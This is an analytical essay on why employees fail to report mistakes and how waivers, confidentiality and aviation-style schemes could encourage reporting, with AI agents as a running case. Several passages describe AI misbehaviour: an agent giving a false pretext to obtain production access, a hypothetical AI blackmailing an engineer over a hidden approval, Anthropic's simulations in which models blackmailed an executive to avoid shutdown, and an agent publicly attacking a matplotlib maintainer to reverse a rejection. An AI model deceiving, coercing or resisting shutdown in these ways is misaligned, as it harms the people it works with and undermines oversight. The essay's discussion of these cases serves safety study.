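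Many people do not know how to report even ordinary fraud. Sun and colleagues recruited 89 American adults online and gave them a scenario in which they received a phishing message that imitated a well-known company. The participants had to find somewhere to report it or decide not to. Before the task, 45% did not know that channels for reporting phishing existed. Of the 74 who tried to report, 62 found a channel. Employees with a reporting button in their email program have an easier job than these members of the public.

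Some workplaces also fail to tell people about reporting. In *Encouraging Organisational Information Security Incident Reporting*, Ballreich, Volkamer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 257 people in Germany and found that 148 had never received any information about security incidents or the duty to report them. They also note that "security incident" has no generally accepted definition, which makes it hard to give people examples. AI adds to the confusion, because the engineer whose agent gave a false reason for requesting access could reasonably see it as a software bug, a security incident or a complaint for the supplier, and might not report it to anyone.

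Staff need to know what to report and how. Ballreich and colleagues recommend naming a single contact whom staff can reach by phone as well as by email or a web form, since malware may have disabled the person's computer. They prefer a list of concrete incidents to an abstract definition, and suggest putting the list on a poster next to the instructions for fires and medical emergencies. They would leave out the details a formal report requires, because these might make reporting look too difficult. Their list includes someone blackmailing or coercing an employee into breaking security rules, which is already close to AI manipulation.

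Even good instructions only help people who read them. Ballreich and colleagues excluded 54 of the 311 people who completed their online study because those 54 had not opened some of the examples, even though they were being paid to take part.

### Effort and doubts about the result

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 89 participants decided not to report. Their most common reason was the time and effort involved (46%), followed by doubt that anything would come of it (38%). These percentages match a base of only 13 people, so they differ by one person. Nearly half of all participants would not report to the company that the message imitated, and their most common reason was doubt that it would help (53%). Many thought the company could do nothing, and about a fifth saw it as another victim they should not bother.

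More than four in five participants tried to report, far above the rates in workplace tests. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that payment, the controlled setting and the wording of the scenario may have raised the figure. People who know that a study is about reporting are also likely to report more often than busy people at work, so this kind of research may overstate reporting rates.

The participants who doubted that reporting would achieve anything had some reason to. Sun and colleagues built harmless phishing websites imitating several companies and reported them. Nobody accessed or scanned 28.5% of the reported sites, and only 13.9% were blocked. Companies could encourage more reporting by acting on the reports they receive.

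The same may be true of AI. In WRITER's survey, 36% of executives said that their organisation had no formal plan for supervising AI agents, and more than a third were not confident that they could quickly shut down an agent that was causing damage. An employee at such a company who expects a report to go nowhere may be right. Employees could expect even less from a report to the AI's developer, a distant company with millions of users.

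A small reward can compensate people fairly well for spending five minutes on a form, although shortening the form would be cheaper. Incentives work poorly when people doubt that reporting achieves anything. A prize might prompt the first few reports, but people who never hear what happened will still conclude that reporting is pointless. Burda and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which telling people the outcome of their reports appeared to motivate them to keep reporting, and the university in their own study did this after each investigation.

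Chris Novak, a security consultant at Verizon, told IT Brew that many people stay silent because they assume somebody else has already reported the problem. That assumption is often correct for a phishing email sent to the whole company but usually wrong for a private exchange between an operator and an agent, and telling operators so takes little effort.

### Shame

Novak's other explanation was embarrassment at having fallen for the trick. Ballreich and colleagues add that victims will probably try to avoid the embarrassment if they think no one will find out. Someone who typed their password into a fake website may expect the security team to trace it. An engineer who approved an agent's request leaves only a normal-looking approval in the logs, so silence is safer for them than for most phishing victims.

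For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 people who had worked with infectious agents in laboratories. The reasons they listed for keeping quiet included stigma, a reputation for clumsiness and the view of mistakes as personal failures. One described a colleague who was retrieving HIV samples from liquid nitrogen without the required goggles. The vials burst and drops went into the colleague's eyes. The colleague was so afraid of a scolding that they needed a lot of persuasion to tell the supervisor and get medical help.

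If fear of a scolding kept people from speaking up even when they risked HIV, a gift card probably wouldn't persuade them to report. A reward might even discourage reporting by drawing attention to the person who receives it. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that written information can do much about shame, because shame depends on the organisation's culture. One laboratory supervisor in Vijayan's study did change that culture, but the team took two to three years to stop seeing incident reports as negative. Even then, people decided for themselves which incidents were bad enough to mention.

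Confidential discussions may be a quicker way to get people to talk about their mistakes. Another of Vijayan's interviewees doubted people would expose their errors in incident reports, but thought small confidential discussions would be hugely beneficial. A deployer could try this with operators who use the same AI system, since someone who hears that two colleagues approved the same bad request has less reason to be ashamed.

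### Fear of punishment

Employers can use incentives to address fear of punishment more directly than the other reasons for silence, because they control the punishment. Twelve of the 15 laboratory workers in Vijayan's study said that their organisation had a reporting system but that people used it only for serious incidents. Besides stigma, they mentioned blame, fear of losing their job, complicated paperwork and targets of zero incidents. A worker felt a scratch when a needle pierced the glove they were wearing to handle dengue virus. They found no mark on their skin and told nobody, although the protocol required a report. This near miss resembles the engineer's case, in which the agent gave a false reason but nothing had broken.

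In another laboratory, senior staff taught newcomers to fill centrifuge tubes by eye instead of weighing them to make sure they balanced. When the centrifuge exploded, everyone blamed the last person to use it, though nobody had been balancing the tubes. Similarly, if all the engineers on a team routinely tell an agent to stop asking for permission, whoever reports the first bad outcome may take the blame for the whole team's habit.

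Vijayan contrasts the laboratories with commercial aviation, where all five interviewees said that the law required a just culture policy and that failing to report a safety event was illegal. The contrast is suggestive but weak evidence, because all 20 people came from Vijayan's own network and the two groups answered different questions. Vijayan asked laboratory workers whether they associated reporting with fear, and asked aviation workers how their industry rewarded and supported it. Aviation workers also have both a legal duty to report and protection when they do, so their answers cannot show which matters more.

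A promise not to punish also has to be believable. One laboratory worker said that even when managers promise not to assign blame, "we cannot be sure that no action will be taken". The same worker feared the repercussions of reporting a senior colleague. People who have seen a colleague suffer for an honest report will probably give that experience more weight than a new policy.

Employees also need to understand which mistakes a promise of no punishment covers. Ballreich and colleagues wrote a notice telling employees they had a duty to report security incidents and promising not to punish them for incidents they had caused through slight negligence. Gross negligence, a particularly serious lack of care, remained punishable. Each of the 257 online participants read one of nine versions of the notice, then classified nine scenarios as slightly negligent, grossly negligent, intentional or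 none of these. Participants whose notice had no examples classified an average of 4.51 scenarios correctly. A short set of examples made no significant difference, and a long one raised the average to 5.22.

So even after reading the most detailed version, people misjudged nearly four scenarios in nine. Someone in that position cannot be sure whether the waiver protects them, so the safest choice is to say nothing. AI would make the judgement harder, because there are few precedents for how carefully an operator should check an agent's claims.

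Ballreich and colleagues also compared friendly and legalistic introductions to the notice. They found no significant difference in the emotions these provoked, so they chose the most legalistic one, which suited employers best. But the participants were online workers with nothing to confess. An employee who has just given an agent access to the production servers might react differently to a paragraph about legal duties. The researchers also did not measure whether any version would make people more willing to report.

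The notice then went to all the staff of a German energy company with about 240 employees, 24 of whom gave feedback through a questionnaire. This feedback can show how some readers received the text, but not whether more incidents were reported. Ballreich and colleagues describe the company as employee-friendly and already open about errors, so a harder test would be a workplace where people expect to lose their jobs over a mistake.

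## When is owning up in a person's own interest?

An employee who expects a heavy penalty for a mistake may still do better by reporting it, if the company would probably have found out anyway. A small model makes the comparison explicit. Let *s* be the penalty after a report, *h* the embarrassment and effort of making it, and *b* the value the person places on helping. Let *p* be the chance that the company finds out without a report, and *S* the penalty in that case. The person reports if

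*s* + *h* − *b* < *pS*

The left side is the person's certain loss from speaking up. The right side is their average loss from staying silent, since they lose *S* only if the company finds out.

Suppose the engineer who gave the coding agent access to the production servers would face a penalty *S* of 100 if found out, which might stand for losing the job. The engineer puts the chance of discovery, *p*, at 0.1, the embarrassment of reporting at 4 and the value of helping at 2. Silence then has an expected loss of 10, and reporting has a loss of *s* + 2, where *s* is the penalty after reporting. Reporting is therefore the better choice only if *s* is below 8, and a formal warning could easily exceed that. If better logs raise *p* to 0.3, the expected loss from silence rises to 30, and reporting is better whenever *s* is below 28. Better logs can therefore lead to more reports even if most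 of the logs go unread, provided staff know that the logs exist.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a low chance of discovery makes reporting hard to encourage. The engineer's approval looks normal in the records, so *p* may be closer to 0.01. The expected loss from silence would then be 1. Reporting would mean a loss of 2 even with no penalty, because *h* exceeds *b* by 2, so the engineer would keep quiet. A sanction waiver like those in aviation can bring *s* down to zero but no lower, so the company would have to make reporting less embarrassing or pay a reward.

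A bystander normally faces no penalty for reporting or for staying silent, so only *h* and *b* affect the decision. A one-click button can therefore make a big difference to whether bystanders report, but it does little for someone whose main worry is *s*.

Doubt about whether anything was wrong makes silence more attractive. Suppose the engineer thinks there is only an even chance that the agent's reason was false. The value of helping halves to 1, because a report about nothing helps nobody, but the engineer still has to admit to approving the request without checking it. If the company would punish the unchecked approval in any case, reporting is now in the engineer's interest only if *s* is below 7, which is a small drop. If the company would punish it only when the reason was false, doubt also halves the expected punishment for silence, and *s* has to be below 2. In that second case,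 an engineer who thinks the chance is less than one in three would not report even with *s* at zero. Asking staff to report events instead of manipulation removes much of this doubt.

### How far can a company cut the penalty?

A company that wants more reports could cut *s*, but people might then take less care. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) found in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that if the penalty for reporters equals the expected penalty for silence, or is just under it, people report and deterrence does not weaken.

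In their basic model, each person decides whether to commit a harmful act that brings them some gain. An authority examines people at random with probability *p*, and those it finds guilty pay a penalty *S*. People therefore commit the act if their gain is at least *pS*. Suppose the authority offers a smaller penalty, *s*, to anyone who confesses, and does not examine those people. The guilty confess if *s* is no more than *pS*. If the authority sets *s* equal to *pS*, someone considering the act expects to pay the same as before, so the same people commit it, but the authority has fewer people to examine. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees had broken a rule, checking one person in ten would take 100 examinations if nobody confessed and 90 if all the guilty did.

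Kaplow and Shavell wrote mainly about public law, but they suggest that employers could use the same approach with staff who admit to drug use or petty theft. Although an honest mistake is not a choice in the way that theft is, people do choose how carefully to check an agent's claim, and the analysis also covers acts that cause harm only some of the time.

Their model leaves out embarrassment and the wish to help. Once these are included, the company has to set *s* at 8 instead of 10 to keep the engineer's total loss from a reported mistake at 10. The engineer then loses the same amount from a mistaken approval whether or not they report it. With *s* at zero, they lose only 2 from a reported mistake, so they have less reason to check the agent's next claim.

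### Where the assumptions fail

The basic result assumes that people see no difference between a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. Some people would accept a certain loss of more than 10 to avoid the uncertainty, and Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting then works even better. Employees may instead prefer the gamble. Kaplow and Shavell suspect that the first year of a prison sentence hurts more than an additional one, and a first black mark on an employee's record may also hurt disproportionately. If a formal warning feels half as bad as dismissal, the engineer will stay silent and risk being caught.

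Investigators also make mistakes. If the company reviewed the engineer's approval but had only a 50% chance of spotting the false reason, the real chance of discovery would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and *s* would have to be below 3.

People's estimates of *p* matter more than the true figure. Kaplow and Shavell note that people may stay silent because they underestimate the penalty or the chance of discovery, don't realise they did anything wrong, or know from their own circumstances that discovery is unlikely. The engineer, who knows that nothing has broken, belongs in the last group. A company that sets *s* to suit the average *p* will hear nothing from people whose own *p* is far below average, and theirs are the incidents it is least likely to find by other means.

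Colleagues can impose penalties too. If the company responds to the report by restricting the agent, the engineer's teammates lose a tool they like and may hold it against the engineer. If their displeasure amounts to a penalty of 5, the company's own penalty has to be below 3 for reporting to be in the engineer's interest. Keeping the reporter's name confidential might encourage reporting more than a further cut in *s*.

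Finally, reports cost money to process. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, with a one-in-ten chance of examination, confessions save money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a confession and collecting the penalty. A company that wants to know about AI manipulation can probably ignore this limit, because the formula includes only the savings on examinations, and the company would gain far more by stopping the agent.

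### When an early report is worth a full waiver

Kaplow and Shavell mention the value of stopping harm early only in a footnote, with a toxic spill as the example. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) makes clean-up part of the theory. A company that stays silent cleans up only when an authority catches it, so confessions have an extra value that Kaplow and Shavell's model leaves out.

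This can justify a penalty of zero even if some people become careless. Suppose staff at a company make 100 mistaken approvals a year, and each does 100 units of harm if nobody reports it. With *s* at 8, people report 20 of them. A full waiver raises the share reported to half, but staff take less care and make 110 mistakes. The ten extra mistakes add 1,000 units of potential harm, and the waiver brings in 35 more reports. The waiver reduces total harm if each early report prevents more than about 29 of the 100 units.

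The engineer's report would probably pass that test, since the company could withdraw the agent's access before the agent misused it.

A reward for owning up makes *s* negative. It may be worth paying when the chance of discovery is so low that people would stay silent even with a full waiver. Kaplow and Shavell accept that rewards for honesty could improve on their scheme, but note that enforcers did not pay such rewards in practice. The reward has to be small enough that nobody would approve a bad request just to report it.

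### Companies that disclose their own pollution

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reducing fines for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) explains that the EPA divides a fine into the money a company gained by breaking the rule and an extra amount for the gravity of the violation. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the whole extra amount if the company found the violation through systematic self-audits, disclosed it within 21 days, corrected it within 60, took steps to prevent another and cooperated throughout. A company that found the violation some other way but met the other conditions pays a quarter of the extra amount. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that may cause serious harm.

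If the model is right, companies should disclose more when they expect the agency to catch them. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, cite several studies that found this, including one of their own. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or targeted them for closer scrutiny. Some of the targeted facilities were also invited to disclose. For example, the EPA wrote to small steel mills offering a "unique opportunity" to comply before it stepped up inspections. The letter raised *p* and also reminded the mills that they could report, so it is hard to tell which had more effect.

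Other evidence goes against the model. Stretesky, in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 controls and found no sign that inspections or enforcement made disclosure more likely. Toffel and Short compared facilities rather than companies, and an inspection at one plant may not worry managers at another. *Coming Forward* covers more than 2,500 public firms, 170 of which voluntarily corrected their published earnings after wrongdoing. Formal regulatory sanctions made firms less likely to come forward, while informal pressure from other firms in their industry made them more likely to. One explanation is that tough sanctions raise *s* along with *S*, since a firm that confesses to false accounts can't count on leniency. Pressure from peers may work through *h*, because confessing is less embarrassing when others have done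 it. An employer that improves its logs but still punishes people who report might therefore get no more reports than before.

The kinds of violation that companies disclosed fit the model better. Pfaff and colleagues found that failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of violations disclosed under the policy, but only 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. In one EPA newsletter, 511 of 600 disclosed violations came from a single telephone company, GTE, which had not notified state agencies and fire departments about batteries filled with sulphuric acid. The fines the EPA proposed before any reduction also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious. Employers should expect the same pattern, with many reports of an agent getting a date wrong and few from people who gave it access to the servers. A high number of reports would then be little evidence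 that people were reporting the serious cases.

Companies also had reason to doubt the authorities' goodwill. A costly audit by the brewer Coors of its plant in Golden, Colorado, found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. Such cases led to calls to protect companies that disclosed violations, but Pfaff and colleagues point out that the EPA's policy was only a guideline for its officials and contained no enforceable promise.

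Facilities that disclosed violations seem to have benefited. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of these facilities, particularly those with good records, and that the facilities later improved their compliance. Lenient inspectors could explain part of the improvement, because they may record fewer violations. But the study also found better environmental performance, which is harder to attribute to leniency. An employer could similarly let engineers who report mistakes keep their permissions, so that reporting earns them trust.

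### Cartel members who confess

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many competition authorities have leniency policies, which reduce or waive the fine for a member that confesses. Authorities cannot count the cartels they never detect, so researchers have tested these policies in the laboratory.

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play a pricing game in pairs, each person acting as a firm. Each firm earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price and 180 if both charged the most profitable joint price. A firm that agreed to the joint price and then undercut its partner could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. Any pair that discussed prices counted as a cartel. In the groups with enforcement, an authority had a 10% chance each round of discovering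 the cartel and fining both members 200 points. Either member could also report the cartel, on terms that differed between groups.

| Rule | What a lone reporter paid | Pairs without a cartel that formed one | Cartels that a member reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Reporting not possible | 71.6% | n/a |
| Fine only | 200 | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Leniency | 0 | 17.8% | 50.7% |
| Reward | Received 200 | 22.0% | 93.7% |

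With a fine and no leniency, players did better to stay silent. The authority had about a 43% chance of discovering an unreported cartel over all later rounds with the same partner, so a player who stayed silent could expect to lose 85 points, while one who confessed lost 200. Even so, when one firm had undercut the other, the cheated partner reported the cartel in 29% of cases. These players gave up 200 points to make the cheat lose 200, so revenge was a very large *b* for them.

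Removing the penalty for a lone reporter raised reporting from 9% to 51%. It also led to fewer cartels, which seems to answer the worry about deterrence, but the reason probably doesn't apply to an engineer who has approved an agent's request. Leniency made cartels risky because a partner could undercut the agreed price, report the cartel and leave the other to pay the whole fine. The engineer usually has no such partner, so a waiver would not make them more careful in this way. A company also shouldn't favour whoever reports first, as the experiment did, because it wants to hear from everyone the agent misled.

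Rewards led players to report nearly every cartel, but also to try to form cartels more often, at 48% of opportunities compared with 38% under leniency. Bigoni and colleagues found that the cartels formed under the reward rule were mainly attempts to collect the reward at the partner's expense. More reporting did not always reduce harm, either. Under leniency, average prices were no lower than with no enforcement, because the surviving cartels were more stable.

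The players were anonymous, so *h* was close to zero. A company that waives its penalties should expect a smaller increase than the rise from 9% to 51%, because its employees have to face their colleagues afterwards.

### A hidden mistake as leverage

The longer people wait to own up, the more it harms them. Suppose the penalty for a prompt report is 5. On the day the colleague mentions the tests, the engineer's total harm from reporting is the penalty of 5, plus 4 for embarrassment, minus 2 for the value of helping. That comes to 7, which is less than the 10 from staying silent. A month later the engineer has to explain the silence as well as the approval, so the penalty might be 20 and the embarrassment 12. The value of helping may have dropped to 1, because the agent has already used its access. The harm from reporting is now 31, while the harm from silence is only 30, even with the better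 logs. If the agent asks for wider access in the meantime, a refusal might draw attention to the first approval, so the engineer has a reason to approve that request too.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend larger reductions for people who confess before investigators have much evidence. That rewards promptness, but the company should still offer some reduction to people who confess later. In this example, with the better logs, any penalty under 19 for a late confession would be enough to make the engineer report.

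Anyone who knows about the hidden mistake can also use it for blackmail. Suppose an AI system, or an attacker who controls it, threatens to reveal the first approval unless the engineer grants another. With the old logs, the engineer loses about 20 on average by complying, 10 for each of the two approvals. They lose close to 100 by refusing and staying silent, and 31 by confessing, so complying brings the smallest loss. If the company waived the penalty even for late reports, the engineer would lose only 11 by confessing and would do better to report both the mistake and the threat.

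So far the evidence that AI systems make such threats comes mostly from simulations. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended the blackmail tests of Claude Opus 4 to 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. In one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately blocked the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal, and at the time they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

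Developers have since replaced those models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, though their own simulations found other failures in newer models, such as secretly altering code. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that Anthropic still treats the problem as active. A deployer's instructions may also matter. *From 8B to Frontier*, which extends the blackmail tests to 22 models, cites an earlier result in which permissive instructions raised one small model's blackmail rate from 18% to 68%.

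Lynch and colleagues also describe a real attempt at coercion. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Because the agent attacked him publicly instead of threatening to reveal a secret, he could complain without confessing anything.

An employer's waiver would not have protected the executive in Anthropic's scenario, because the secret had nothing to do with work. In such cases, the employer can let staff report a threat without revealing the secret. When the secret is a mistake at work, the employer can make the threat much weaker, because it decides what happens to staff who confess.

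## Does protection from punishment bring in more reports?

Aviation authorities have promised leniency since the 1970s to people who report their own mistakes. The US version grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

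In May 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened a reporting programme. It offered to waive disciplinary action against people who promptly reported an incident, unless the incident involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. But pilots still had to report to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the programme received no reports in six months, and the airline pilots' union told the FAA that reports could not go to the FAA itself.

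The FAA then asked NASA, the US space agency, to take over. NASA does research on aviation but cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and Billings counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting and using the scheme.

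Both schemes came with a waiver, so the waiver can't explain why pilots avoided the FAA's and used NASA's. The contrast may be less stark than it looks, because the figure of zero comes from an article written some forty years later. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed ASRS, mentions only misgivings within aviation about the FAA's role. But he also thought the choice of recipient mattered more than the waiver, which nobody in the industry had specifically asked for in 1975 and 1976. He distinguished "use immunity", which stops an authority using a report against the person who made it, from "transactional immunity", which stops the authority punishing that person for the event at all. He could imagine a reporting system succeeding without transactional immunity, but considered use immunity essential.

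### What happens to a report

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can file a report online or on paper. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) reproduces the general form. The reporter writes their name, address and telephone numbers in a strip at the top. They enter details such as the weather and the type of aircraft in boxes below it, and describe what happened in the space that follows.

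Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look first for crimes and accidents, which the system does not cover and the form warns people not to report. NASA forwards these reports with the reporter's name still attached, sending those about crimes to the Justice Department, those about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and both kinds to the FAA.

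With any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then deletes the names of people and companies and makes the date and time less exact. In the public database, the airport often becomes "ZZZ". NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy, so the reporter holds the proof of filing. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported in 2010 that NASA had access to identifying details for no more than 90 days. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert without those details to whoever can fix it. For example, a review of ASRS reports found a risk of midair collisions near a parachuting centre at a Nevada airport, and the centre's drop zone moved.

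According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. A company that deploys AI systems would struggle to match that. If an engineer reported that a coding agent had asked for production access on a false pretext, the company could probably use its permission logs to narrow the reporter down to one or two people. An anonymous report could still warn other teams about the pretext, but it would not be enough for the company to identify which permission to withdraw.

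### What the waiver removes

FAA rules forbid the agency to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. The waiver therefore matters only if the FAA learns about the event in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. The pilot can then produce the strip, and the FAA imposes no fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

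1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
3. The FAA has not found, in an enforcement action, that the person committed any other violation in the previous five years.
4. The person proves that they sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

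The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke a rule. As the third condition is worded, that finding would count against the pilot if the FAA discovered another violation within five years. The pilot could still file reports, and the FAA still couldn't use them as evidence, but the waiver would no longer protect the pilot from a penalty.

A pilot can file a report without telling the FAA anything, and gains some protection from punishment if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. An engineer who reported to a manager would be in a worse position, because the report itself might be how the company found out. An employer that handles its own reports therefore has to promise more than the FAA does if it wants to make reporting equally safe.

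Some of these conditions would suit AI better than others. An engineer who learns the next day that an agent's reason was false could easily report within 10 days of finding out. The version of the waiver that Reynard quotes counted the 10 days only from the violation, so the FAA has since allowed for late discovery. The phrase "should have been aware" would fit less well, because a company could argue that the engineer should have checked the reason before approving the request. The five-year condition would fit badly, because an operator who approves dozens of requests a day may be misled several times in five years, and the company needs the later reports as much as the first.

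The FAA narrowed its original waiver in 1979 after a controversy over whether reporters should have immunity at all, and the reporting system's industry advisers accepted the change. Reynard thought that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. Employers might therefore start with a promise they can keep, since withdrawing a generous one would probably do more damage than never having made it.

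### Fifty years of counts

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The total since 1976 has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, of which 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics.

The waiver conditions that Reynard set out in the 1990s are nearly the same as those the FAA published in 2021, so a more generous waiver did not cause this growth. A better explanation is that many airlines now forward their employees' reports to NASA electronically. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, estimates that ASRS will receive up to 126,000 reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85%) of them. The remaining 18,900 come to about 1,600 a month, which is still four times the early rate, but filing has become easier and US aviation has grown.

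NASA warns against treating report counts as incident rates, because people choose whether to report, some may be more willing than others, and NASA does not verify what they write (*ASRS Database Online*). Hooey quotes Billings's view that the value of incident reports lies in careful study of the stories, not in counting events.

Yearly report totals can easily change for reasons other than protection from punishment. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and were back at 106,087 in 2023. The 2020 drop is no sign that pilots became less honest. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* describes how NASA welcomed the 2023 total. But the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats a fall in reports from charter operators as an encouraging sign of better safety,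 though the foundation promises to check for "Reporting Fatigue". Both readings may be right, but if a rise and a fall can both be good news, we can't judge from the totals whether protection works.

Reynard found that people had confessed to human errors, often in detail, in more than 70% of the 297,000 reports received by the mid-1990s. So the system does receive self-incriminating reports, which are what an AI deployer needs. But the waiver was not the only reason people reported. According to AOPA's article, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so those reporters had no penalty to avoid.

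### A committee inside the airline

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), a national scheme since 1997, is a closer model for most employers because reports go to the reporter's own company. By 2021 it covered 262 operators, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021). It received more than 100,000 reports a year, according to FAA (2018).

FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) specifies a committee of three to review the reports: a manager from the company, a representative of the employees or their union, and an FAA inspector. They decide by consensus whether to accept a report and what should happen next. Each member must be able to live with the decision, even if they would have chosen differently. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report. The members' superiors are not supposed to overrule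 them on individual cases.

If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who made it. The committee may ask for retraining or counselling, which the company should keep out of the person's training record and personnel file. Anyone who fails to complete it satisfactorily loses the protection.

The committee rejects reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of events outside the person's job. It also rejects reports involving what the FAA calls the "Big Five": crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may reject a report of a violation that repeats one it has already dealt with. Lateness can count against a report unless it was the only way the FAA learned of the event. Since 2018, US law has presumed a report acceptable unless the committee finds otherwise.

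The consequences of rejection depend on the reason. If a report is rejected because it involves one of the Big Five, the FAA and the company may use the whole report against the person who filed it. If it is rejected for another reason, the FAA may use basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation to start its own investigation, but must find its evidence elsewhere. The company may also discipline someone based on information it obtained without the report's help.

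A deployer of AI systems would need that last restriction. The engineer's approval is already in the logs, so a manager could read the report, open the logs and then claim to be acting on the logs alone. A promise that covered only the words of the report would give the engineer almost no protection. It should also cover any record the employer opened because of the report.

ASAP can also reach people who have not come forward. If a report implicates a colleague, the committee can invite that colleague to file one too, with the same protection. If the colleague doesn't respond in time, the FAA may investigate the possible violation. An employer that learned an agent had given a false reason could send a similar invitation to everyone who had approved a request because of it. The invitation would make silence riskier, and people would learn from it that the agent had fooled others too.

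Some evidence suggests that these schemes uncover events that would otherwise stay hidden. InvestigateWest reported that FAA officials had told congressional investigators they would not otherwise know about 95% of the incidents revealed through ASRS and the airlines' scheme. This is an official estimate relayed by journalists, and it covers only the FAA's knowledge, not the airlines'. It also doesn't show how many people would have reported without protection. But it suggests that the FAA gives up few penalties by promising leniency, since it would rarely have found the violations otherwise.

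### When the protection covers too much or too little

In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) committee to accept the accident into the program, and it did. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA's member of the committee had previously flown for the same airline. He later gave the airline confidential information about a complaint against the decision.

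The auditors objected that accepting the accident gained nothing, because the authorities investigate every fatal accident anyway. ASRS already excluded accidents, and the auditors wanted ASAP to do the same. The argument also applies to AI. If an agent deleted a live database and everyone knew who had approved the command, the event would be known without a waiver. But a waiver might still persuade the operator to explain what the agent had told them, which a log of approvals would not record.

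Some committees had come to see ASAP as an amnesty and opposed any corrective action. Many pilots saw extra training or a check flight as punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways left the scheme over action taken against people who had reported. Delta's pilots left in December 2006 and came back in January 2009, and US Airways had also rejoined by the time of the audit.

These walkouts are some of the better evidence that protection matters, because the pilots left a reporting scheme over how it treated the people who used it. But they were collective decisions in labour disputes, and they don't show how many individual pilots would have stopped reporting. The scheme's confidentiality rules also prevented the DOT Office of Inspector General from examining the airlines' ASAP data.

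### What else changed when reports rose

One of the clearest increases in reporting came from US air traffic controllers. According to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012), the number of reports they sent directly to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) each year from 2001 to 2011 peaked at 1,689 in 2006. A new scheme for controllers then began sending ASRS copies of its reports, and supplied 8,474 in 2010, the first full year of this arrangement. ASRS officials also found the new reports more candid and detailed.

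But controllers could already report to NASA in confidence, with protection from discipline. The new scheme added a labour agreement, a revised FAA policy, a secure website and local committees that could investigate and resolve problems. Any of these might have raised the total. The increase also seems to have faded. In 2010, the new scheme's reports averaged about 700 a month. Controllers' reports averaged 384 a month in 2022, according to *Whether Report?* by Norman, a pilot and researcher, and NASA received 266 in February 2026. Controllers may be having fewer incidents, the scheme may be forwarding fewer reports, or trust may have declined.

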